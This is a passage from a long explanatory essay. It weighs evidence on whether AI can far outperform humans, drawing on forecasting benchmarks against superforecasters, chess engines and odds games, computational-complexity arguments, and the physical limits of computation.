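Superforecasters can also predict events further ahead. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a finding by Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters distinguished what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. (Sotala gives 100 days instead of 60.) Subject knowledge seems to matter less than one might expect. In a later tournament on risks to humanity, superforecasters and specialists did equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

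### Bias, noise and missing information

In 2021, Ville Satopää, Tetlock, Mellers and a colleague published a model that divides forecasting error into three parts. *Bias* is a consistent tilt, such as always overestimating the chance of change. *Noise* is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when a forecaster would give a different answer on a different day. *Missing information* is evidence the forecaster fails to pick up that would separate the events that will happen from those that won't.

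Suppose that half of a tournament's questions are about events with an 80% chance of happening, given all public information, and the other half are about events with a 20% chance. A perfect forecaster, who knows which are which, says 80% or 20%. Her expected Brier score is

$$0.8 \times (1-0.8)^2 + 0.2 \times (0-0.8)^2 = 0.16$$

on the 80% events, and the same on the others. Nobody who relies on public information can expect to do better.

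Now let $p$ be an event's true chance, $m$ the average chance of all the events that look the same to a less capable forecaster, $b$ her bias and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of her noise. Her expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathbb{E}[(p-m)^2] + \sigma^2 + b^2.$$

The first term is the 0.16, and the others are the costs of missing information, noise and bias. (Satopää and colleagues measure the three parts on a different scale, on which they don't simply add up.)

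| Forecaster | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.16 |
| Always 5 percentage points too high | 0.1625 |
| Random errors of about 10 points | 0.17 |
| Can't tell the two kinds apart on half the questions, and says 50% | 0.205 |
| All three faults | 0.2175 |

In the tournament data, Satopää and colleagues found that reducing noise helped consistently, whether the improvement came from training people, putting them in teams or picking out the best. Machines can easily reduce noise by answering a question several times and taking the median. A simple formula can also correct some systematic errors. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, describes a language model that scored 0.0999 on 177 past questions, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. After the researchers rescaled the model's probabilities, it scored 0.0934, better than the crowd, though they hadn't rescaled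 the crowd's forecasts.

Averaging forecasts doesn't remove a bias that all the forecasters share. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Some specialists answer that events given a 5% chance will sometimes happen even when the forecasters are good, and that the misses are roughly one mistake because AI abilities tend to advance together.

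In the example, removing all bias and noise would only lower the last forecaster's score to 0.205. The remaining 0.045 requires information, and this may be where machines can gain most. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. That information was public, but few human forecasters would have had time to look for it.

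### Nobody observes the true chance

The example took the 80% and 20% for granted. In reality, an event either happens or doesn't, and nobody sees what its chance was.

Imagine a second world in which public information settles every outcome, so a perfect forecaster would always say 0% or 100% and score 0. The best forecaster in this world says 80% or 20%, and the outcome she favors occurs four times out of five. She has the same calibration and the same score of 0.16 as the perfect forecaster in the first world, even though she could remove all of her error and he has no room for improvement. No analysis of their forecasts and outcomes could distinguish the two cases. A better forecaster in the second world would reveal the difference, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that forecasts can't improve.

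Researchers can estimate probabilities directly in a game by replaying it many times from the same position. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, according to Astral Codex Ten. If one side wins 800 of 1,000 replays of a saved game, its chance of winning from that position was about 80%, and researchers can compare forecasts with that number instead of a single outcome. They can also change one thing in the saved game and measure its effect. However, a limit on forecasting accuracy in Freeciv can't be assumed to apply to world politics.

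Absolute scores are also hard to interpret because they depend on the questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If half of the questions in the example instead had a true chance of 98% or 2%, a perfect forecaster would score about 0.02 on those, and her average would fall from 0.16 to 0.09 with no change in her skill.

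This makes some famous results hard to interpret. Sotala reports that the superforecasters' Brier score fell from 0.25 in the tournament's first year to 0.07 by the end of the second. Those scores are on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, and correspond to 0.125 and 0.035 on the 0-to-1 scale used here. The superforecasters may well have improved, but they were also answering different questions. A score of 0.035 shows that the second year's questions were mostly far more predictable than an 80–20 choice.

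### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games like chess give people the wrong idea about superintelligence. Machines beat people at chess because it rewards very fast calculation, and they think few real tasks are like that. In many others, they write, there is a high "irreducible error" that comes from the randomness of the events themselves, and human performance is already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. (They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.)

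Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the prediction needs care, because it's unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. Someone who counts bias and noise as minor failings could accept a large AI lead without giving up the prediction. The essay also gives no estimate of the irreducible error, which would be difficult to produce because a long record of human forecasts can't provide it.

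The prediction would be wrong if AI systems clearly and repeatedly beat the best human teams on questions about elections, wars and treaties, because that would show the humans weren't at the limit.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have memorised them. Half of the 500 questions in each round are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as conflict records, economic statistics and share prices. The other half are *market questions*, taken from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price acts as a probability. Market questions more often require judgment about one-off events.

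The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of progress for language models, and projected parity in November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported likely parity in July 2026, four months earlier than projected. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

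The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and Cassi's system ($p = 0.41$) or the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind ($p$ between 0.14 and 0.16). This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, but the Institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024. They and the newest models have no questions in common, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 of their market questions that have resolved, and the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017, compared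 with −0.022 for Cassi.

ForecastBench publishes these results on a scale from 0 to 100, the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier). Dominus noticed that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The benchmark converts their adjusted score using the average difficulty of all its market questions, so the addition of harder questions lowered their index, just as easy questions would raise it.

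Another complaint is that the questions come with the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and says that nobody has examined whether the leading systems do more than aggregate prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the concern is reasonable. When ForecastBench ran its own baseline models without the price, they scored 51.5 on the index, barely above the 50 that anyone gets by always saying 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, which is less than the 70.9 they would have got by copying it.

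Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market price on the day they were due, which was ten days more recent than the price in the question. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the later price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest. Both did significantly better without the correction, and leaving it out seems fair because other people had singled them out beforehand.

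The best humans, the best machine and the market score within about 0.02 Brier points of one another. This could be because all three are near a ceiling, or because they use the same news and prices, just as the 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge made similar predictions from the same survey. The questions also leave limited room for a large lead, because half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

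### Pros, bots and the Metaculus Cup

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions at nearly the same time. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the season from January to April 2026. Ten professionals spent up to three days on each of 99 questions and could discuss them with each other. The bots answered during the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten bots that had done best on other questions into a team forecast.

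The score for a yes-or-no event that happens is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{Pros' probability}},$$

which is the difference in log loss, measured in hundredths of a nat. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team averaged −20, meaning that it typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the average was −1.25, or about 1% lower. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts it at −0.26 for the summer, which is indistinguishable from a tie ($p = 0.935$). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

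The bots haven't overtaken a team of trained humans, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Their reason for it, that humans are already at the limit, is harder to assess. If it's right, the bots should level off at zero, a tie with the humans, which would fit the lack of a significant change between spring and summer. But two seasons are too few to tell levelling off from a pause, and bots that were improving steadily would also pass through zero. Telling the Future points out that AI agents still can't read some web pages that people can. If they tie with the Pros despite such obvious and fixable handicaps, the ceiling is probably somewhat higher than the Pros' level.

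The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to anyone, with hundreds of entrants each season. On 5 September 2026, an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four startups that had raised over $15 million between them.

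A single win is weak evidence of skill because luck strongly affects who comes first. Suppose the perfect forecaster from the 80–20 example competes with someone who exaggerates to 90% or 10%. The exaggerator's expected Brier score is worse, at 0.17. But over 50 questions, she wins whenever the unlikely outcome occurs seven times or fewer, which happens in about 19% of tournaments. With hundreds of entrants exaggerating in different ways, the perfect forecaster would often lose. The AIs' three places in the top five are better evidence of skill than the win.

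Even a long series of wins would show that the human entrants were below the ceiling, but not how far below. The Hindustan Times notes that the Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. The Cup also covers only four months, so it can't test the multi-year forecasts on which Tetlock's experts did worst. A forecaster at the startup Mantic thinks people are still better at these, although AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

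Betting profits offer a separate test, because a gambler's capital grows only as far as her probabilities are better than the market's. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, which is a 55,000-fold gain. A gambler with no advantage, betting at fair prices, has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying her money that much, whatever system she uses. Kalshi has so many customers that a few might do it by luck, but skill is the likelier explanation for someone who builds forecasting software. If so, the gain shows that some market prices were wrong, but not that prices in general are far from the best possible forecast, because a gambler can skip questions on which she has no advantage.

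### Forecasts that change what they predict

Voters, investors and governments can react to forecasts about themselves. Let $r(f)$ be the true chance of an event once a forecaster has published the probability $f$. Her forecast is correct only if

$$f = r(f).$$

Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast, but her supporters become complacent when she seems safe, so that publishing a forecast $f$ changes her chance to $r(f) = 0.9 - 0.6f$. Publishing 90% lowers her chance to 36%. The only correct public forecast is about 56%. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a correct public forecast always exists in cases like this if people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast.

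But even the correct published forecast is less accurate than the private one, because publishing makes the election less predictable for everyone. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.09 if she keeps the 90% to herself and 0.25 if she publishes the 56%.

A forecast can also fulfil itself. Suppose savers panic if they read that a bank run is likely, so that the chance of a run is 98% after a forecast of 98%, and 2% after a forecast of 2%. Both forecasts are correct, with an expected score of 0.02, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the 2% forecast, even though it makes a run much less likely.

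If reactions to a published forecast aren't continuous, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the police cancel a march whenever the published chance of violence is above 50%. Violence has a 90% chance if the march goes ahead and 10% if it doesn't. Any forecast up to 50% leaves the true chance at 90%, and any higher forecast lowers it to 10%.

The forecaster can avoid the problem here by giving a separate probability for each decision, which is also what the police need to know. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025 and found them significantly worse at such conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. A conditional forecast also doesn't necessarily show the effect of a decision. For example, a bad economy may be more likely after an opposition victory only because the economy was already bad, which helped the opposition win.

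Markets are the clearest case of forecasts that stop being true once people act on them. If several funds' AI systems conclude that a share is underpriced, the funds buy it until it no longer is. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says AI forecasts are probably already having a small effect on markets, because some of his customers trade on them. As more traders use such systems, each trader has less left to predict, however good their system is.

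### Agents that act to be unpredictable

Other people may want a forecast to fail. An army planning an attack, a government about to devalue its currency and a poker player with a weak hand all lose if their opponents know what is coming. Kahneman and Klein, quoted by Sotala, describe poker and warfare as activities in which skill reliably helps but the outcome remains very uncertain.

Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender can guard only one of them. An attack on the guarded side gains nothing, while an attack on the unguarded side gains 3 in the north or 1 in the south. If the attacker always goes north, a good forecaster will predict it. The attacker's safest plan is to choose at random, with a one-quarter chance of going north, because she then gains an average of 0.75 whichever side the defender guards.

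Even a superintelligent defender who knows this plan can only assign a 25% chance to an attack in the north, for an expected Brier score of 0.19. The attacker has deliberately created irreducible uncertainty using only dice and a little arithmetic. More intelligence would help the defender only if the attacker departed from the plan.

Real attackers usually don't choose completely at random. People who try to behave randomly tend to leave patterns, such as switching too often, which a careful opponent can exploit. Attackers also have to prepare. An army can roll dice at the last minute to choose between two targets only if it has troops ready at both. Otherwise, satellite pictures of its troops may reveal the target.

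## Chess and other games, where the only limit is computation

Chess players move in turn, both see the whole board, and the rules involve no chance, so the position contains everything they need to find the best move. Whenever they make a mistake, a better player with the same information could have avoided it. By contrast, an attacker who rolls dice can stay unpredictable because the defender has to commit before seeing the result.

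### Perfect play

Perfect play exists because the value of any position can, in principle, be worked out backwards from the end of the game. Let $v(p)$ be the value of position $p$ to the player whose turn it is, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the game is over, the rules give the value. Otherwise

$$v(p) = \max_{m}\,\big[-v(p_m)\big],$$

where $p_m$ is the position after move $m$. The minus sign is there because whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player. The calculation always ends, since the rules stop a game once each side has made 75 moves without anyone capturing a piece or moving a pawn. (For this purpose, a position includes the count of such moves.)

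A smaller game shows how this works. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player with one or two counters left takes them all and wins. With three, she loses, because either move leaves one or two for her opponent to take. The same reasoning extends to larger piles, so if both play perfectly, the player to move loses when the number of counters is a multiple of three and wins otherwise. Someone who knows this and moves first from a pile of ten will beat any opponent, however intelligent.

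The same procedure applied to chess would show whether White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Most experts expect a draw, but programmers have completed the calculation only for positions with seven or fewer pieces.

### Checkers, Othello and the size of chess

A team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta solved checkers, which has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. *Checkers is solved* (2007) reports that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

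The proof didn't have to cover every line of play, because showing that a player can at least draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. Suppose both players always have ten moves to choose from. There are ten billion ways to play the next ten moves, five by each side, but a program that tries the best moves first can establish the position's value by checking about 200,000 of them. According to the University of Alberta (2007), the team needed to solve only 19 of the three-move openings. The team also worked backwards from the end of the game, so the program cannot lose once ten pieces remain, as Schaeffer explains in Live Science's *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers*.

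Othello has about $10^{28}$ positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that it too is a draw with perfect play. The paper gives a perfect game and reports that if either player departs from it, Takizawa's software can take the other side and at least draw.

Chess is far larger. John Tromp, a computer scientist, took a random sample of two million arrangements of the pieces and, with help from others, worked out which ones a real game could reach. From this he estimates the total given in the title of his paper, *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 \* 10^44*. A computer that examined a billion billion positions a second would need about 15 billion billion years to examine them all.

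These totals are only a rough guide to how hard a game is to solve. Othello has 20 million times as many positions as checkers but was solved only 16 years later. Most legal chess positions are also unrealistic, with several extra queens or other promoted pieces. Gourion, a mathematician at Avignon University, proved that there are fewer than $4 \times 10^{37}$ arrangements in which no pawn has been promoted. That upper bound is still billions of times the figure for Othello, so solving chess completely seems a long way off.

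### How close the best engines are to perfect play

Chess programs, usually called engines, play extremely well even though chess has not been solved. From the normal starting position, two top engines with plenty of time usually draw, so organisers of engine contests choose openings that give one side an advantage. In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the engines play each opening twice, once from each side. *TCEC 27 superfinal book* (2024) describes a set of 50 openings, averaging 8.6 moves, from the games of famous grandmasters.

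Even with chosen openings, about half of the games are draws. The draw rate was 52% in season 26 (My TCEC Experience, *Season 26 superfinal statistics*, 2024) and 47% in season 27 (My TCEC Experience, *Season 27 superfinal statistics*, 2025). Near-perfect engines should draw often if chess is a draw with perfect play, but a high draw rate doesn't prove that engines are near-perfect, because two cautious players of modest strength may also draw often.

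The paired games provide a better test. Two perfect players would always split the points from a pair equally. If the opening was a theoretical win for White, White would win both games, and if it was a theoretical draw, both games would be drawn. When one engine outscores the other over a pair, at least one of them must have made a mistake that changed the theoretical result.

Stockfish played Leela Chess Zero (Leela) in the season 27 final. Leela scored 41.5 points out of 100, according to *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), a forum discussion. Since 47 games were drawn, Stockfish must have won 35 and Leela 18. The games came in 50 pairs, with the engines playing the same opening from both sides. An engine can win at most two games in a pair, so Stockfish's lead of 17 wins means that one engine outscored the other in at least 9 pairs. The true number was probably about twice that or more, because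 an engine rarely wins the same opening from both sides, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 41-50* (2025).

Stockfish isn't perfect either, because Leela won two of the first 25 game pairs in season 28. In the season 29 final, in April 2026, Stockfish beat a newer engine called Reckless by 59 to 41. Chessdom, a chess news site, reports that each season's Stockfish is noticeably stronger than the previous one. The top engines therefore seem close to the best possible results from the normal starting position, where small mistakes rarely turn a draw into a loss, but they still have room to improve in less balanced positions.

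This also makes it hard to estimate the rating of perfect play. Under the Elo system, a player rated $d$ points above her opponent should score on average

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Suppose a perfect player met a top engine 100 times from the normal start, won twice and drew the rest. Her score of 51% would put her only 7 points above the engine. If she scored 60% from unbalanced openings, she would be 70 points above the same engine. An estimate of the maximum rating therefore means little unless it specifies the opponents and the starting positions.

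### Starting without a knight, a rook or a queen

Chess engines are now so much stronger than the best humans that ordinary games between the two are no longer a very informative test. In an *odds game*, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, which shows how much missing material better play can make up for. Volunteers have built versions of the engine Leela for odds games, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers.

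The engine Komodo Dragon had earlier won only 3 of 21 games against grandmasters when it started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that, under the same time limit, the new version of Leela won 14 and drew 2 of 18 games against Aleksandr Lenderman. Players have since tried larger handicaps and different time limits. In the table, "3 + 2" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

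| Opponent | What Leela gave up | Time limit | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 + 10 | 15–3 |
| Awonder Liang, 2024 | Knight | 3 + 2 in 10 of 14 games | 9.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 + 2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, 2025 | Rook | 90 + 30 | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 + 1 | 14–20 |

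Nakamura is one of the strongest blitz players in the world. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he drew a third match, in which Leela started without its queen and the games were even faster. Xiong's match was part of a public challenge with a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that international masters and grandmasters played over 400 games at this time limit, and that only Xiong made a winning score.

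More thinking time favours the humans. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that all six of Liang's losses came at 3 + 2 (three minutes each, plus two seconds per move). The grandmaster Joel Benjamin then won an eight-game match against Leela with a knight's advantage at a classical time limit, which allows hours of thought.

The Jerusalem players also had hours, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. But their average rating was 2166, much lower than Benjamin's. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates from the results that Leela without a rook played at the level of a 2321-rated human. In blitz against top-50 grandmasters, Leela played at a level of 2909 with the same handicap, about 600 points higher. The humans had the same information at both speeds, so nearly all of this difference comes from how much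 they could calculate. Kaufman estimates that at classical time limits, a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight.

These matches measure how many mistakes people make, which isn't quite the same as how well Leela plays. Starting a rook down is almost certainly a theoretical loss, meaning that no amount of skill would save Leela against a perfect opponent. If so, every move Leela could make has the same value, −1, and backward calculation gives no reason to prefer one to another. To win, Leela needs moves that a human is likely to answer badly. The odds versions keep the position complicated and avoid exchanging pieces, since being behind 9 units of material to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat Leela with an extra rook had an accuracy of at least 97%, as the chess site Lichess measures it.

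Kaufman expects odds versions of Leela to improve much faster than engines can in standard chess. That fits the evidence from TCEC. An excellent player has little left to gain from the normal starting position, but a bot that starts a piece down against a human still has much to gain from the human's mistakes.

### The argument from hard problems

Some people argue that difficult computations will keep AI from getting far beyond humans. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in the problem's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have an efficient algorithm. The class NP contains those whose "yes" answers have proofs that an efficient algorithm can check.

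For example, suppose a salesman wants to know whether any round trip through 20 cities is shorter than 1,000 km. There are about 60 million billion possible trips, but anyone can check a proposed one by adding up 20 distances. This problem is also *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, meaning that P is not equal to NP, but nobody has proved it.

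Chess is harder still if we extend it to boards of every size $n \times n$. Any program that always finds the correct value of a position must then take time that grows exponentially with $n$. The proof doesn't depend on whether P equals NP, but it leaves out the rule that ends games after a long stretch without captures. If a task of size $n$ takes $2^n$ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle an $n$ only about ten larger in the same time. The gain from extra computing power is then logarithmic, like the gain from measuring the pinball more precisely.

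The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the argument made by writers such as Ramez Naam. Most problems an intelligent agent faces, including planning, proving theorems and training neural networks, are NP-hard or worse. Such problems can be solved only when they are small, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. It therefore gains only slightly more than they do, and the long-term effects are small. Naam points out that chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, but still find molecules hard to simulate.

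Gwern thinks each of these steps is doubtful or false. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and real problems are often much easier. Programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities in one instance of the traveling salesman problem. Accepting an approximate answer makes problems easier still. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, researchers found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that robots can navigate without good vision systems.

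Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so two agents may face the same exponential growth even if one is a million times faster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, observes that if P is not equal to NP, that would limit brains as well as computers. To outdo people, machines would only need better rules of thumb than evolution gave us.

Small advantages can have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 with the 3358 rating of Komodo, a leading chess engine in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Chess is a good counterexample to the argument that intractability prevents superhuman performance, since its general form is provably intractable, yet engines easily beat the world champion.

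One commenter on Gwern's essay replied that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially for average cases and approximate answers. That seems right, and it explains why cryptography is an exception to much of what Gwern says. Cipher designers look for problems that are hard in almost every case, and a key that is 99% correct usually doesn't decrypt anything. A superintelligence might steal the key or find a flaw in the software, but if the cipher is sound, it couldn't calculate the key. Most planning problems are different, because a route or schedule 1% worse than the best is still very useful.

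### Is human-like behaviour impossible to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more specific argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that building a system with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a decoy.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method. She wants a program of limited length that picks a human-like behaviour more often than chance would. The bar is very low, because her method only needs a reasonable probability of success, and the program only has to beat chance by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become more complex.

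The proof starts from a problem already known to be intractable. Someone receives samples of strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to find out which. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the samples and test the result on new ones. A program that beat chance would reveal that the labels were predictable. Her method would thus solve the intractable problem efficiently, so it can't exist. (This assumes that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, even for methods that use randomness.)

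*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds a gap in this reasoning. Van Rooij and colleagues define the task as learning from human behaviour, but their proof requires a method that works on samples from any source that an efficient program could simulate. Human behaviour is only one such source, and it is highly structured, so a method could learn it well and still fail on the artificial strings.

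Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet is intractable, yet neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's in some ways, and they say this makes their result a reliable lower bound. But they also require success on every source, which makes the task much harder. Legg's sequences that defeat any given predictor have the same limitation, since a constructed worst case may never come up in practice.

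To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it contains something unlearnable. People can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, including some whose results look random. But if the data include their written steps, the procedure may be easy to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, a failure to learn the procedure comes from missing information and doesn't show that learning is computationally hard. Guerzhoy adds that he hasn't proved that machines can learn human-level cognition.

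AlphaZero surpassed people at chess without imitating them, so even a sound proof that machines are limited in how well they can imitate people wouldn't necessarily show a limit on how capable they can become.

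## The one-kilogram computer and the physical limits on computing

Nobody has solved chess because the calculation is too long for any existing computer. Physics limits how much better machines could help. In 2000, the MIT engineer Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, roughly the size of a laptop, could perform at most about $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second and store at most about $2 \times 10^{31}$ bits.

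### Energy limits speed

Whenever a computer performs an operation, part of it changes physical state, for example from 0 to 1. The new state counts as different only if a measurement can reliably tell it from the old one. In 1998, Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that the system's energy limits how fast such a change can happen.

In quantum mechanics, a state is a combination of parts with different energies, and each part oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. If the part with energy $E_n$ has weight $p_n$, the overlap between the starting state and the state after a time $t$ is

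$$S(t) = \sum_n p_n\, e^{-iE_n t/\hbar},$$

where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. The two states are perfectly distinguishable when $S(t) = 0$. The weighted averages of $\cos(E_n t/\hbar)$ and $\sin(E_n t/\hbar)$ must then both be zero. Margolus and Levitin use the fact that $\cos x \ge 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}(x + \sin x)$ for any $x \ge 0$. Setting $x = E_n t/\hbar$ and averaging over the parts makes the cosines and sines disappear, which leaves

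$$0 \ge 1 - \frac{2Et}{\pi\hbar}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t \ge \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E},$$

where $E$ is the average energy above the lowest possible level. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combine this limit with an older one based on the spread of the energies, and show that the combined limit is tight.

Each joule therefore allows at most $6 \times 10^{33}$ operations a second. A kilogram of matter contains $E = mc^2 = 9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, which gives Lloyd's figure of $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second. (The limit is half as high for a computer that passes through a long series of different states as for one that switches back and forth between two.) The computer's design doesn't change this total, because dividing the energy among a thousand processors makes each of them a thousand times slower.

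### Entropy limits memory

A device with $N$ distinguishable states can store $\log_2 N$ bits, so the laptop's memory depends on how many states a kilogram's worth of energy can occupy inside a litre. Physicists count the same states when they calculate entropy. Lloyd treated the computer as a box of light and calculated a memory of $2.13 \times 10^{31}$ bits. Including other kinds of particle would change this little, since 10,000 times as many kinds would raise the memory only tenfold.

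The *Bekenstein bound* is a more general limit. A region of radius $R$ that contains energy $E$ can hold at most

$$I = \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits. For Lloyd's laptop this comes to about $10^{42}$, far more than his box of light could store. Only a black hole reaches the bound. Packing more mass into a litre raises the bound until the litre collapses into a black hole, which happens at about seven times the mass of the Earth. That black hole would hold about $7 \times 10^{67}$ bits, which physicists generally take to be the most that any litre could hold.

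### Why nobody could build it

An ordinary laptop uses almost none of its energy for computing, because nearly all of that energy is in the mass of its particles. To reach Lloyd's limits, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into energy. Its memory would then be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Computing with it would require containing the plasma and controlling every bit.

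The laptop would also have to remove its errors as heat. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat unless fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even then it would need $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

In a less extreme version, the matter stays ordinary and each atomic nucleus stores one bit. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram could then perform about $10^{40}$ operations a second. Getting data in and out would be a problem, because reading even $10^{23}$ bits at a trillion bits a second would take thousands of years.

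At the end of the version published in *Nature*, Lloyd wrote that the gap between computers of the time and the ultimate laptop was 40 orders of magnitude, which Moore's law would close in 250 years (quoted in a mailing-list post by Clark, 2000). He thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long.

### Erasing information produces heat

The energy in Lloyd's speed limit is energy that the computer contains, and it doesn't have to use it up. A separate limit, *Landauer's principle*, concerns the energy that a computer turns into heat. Erasing one bit at temperature $T$ releases at least

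$$k_B T \ln 2 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

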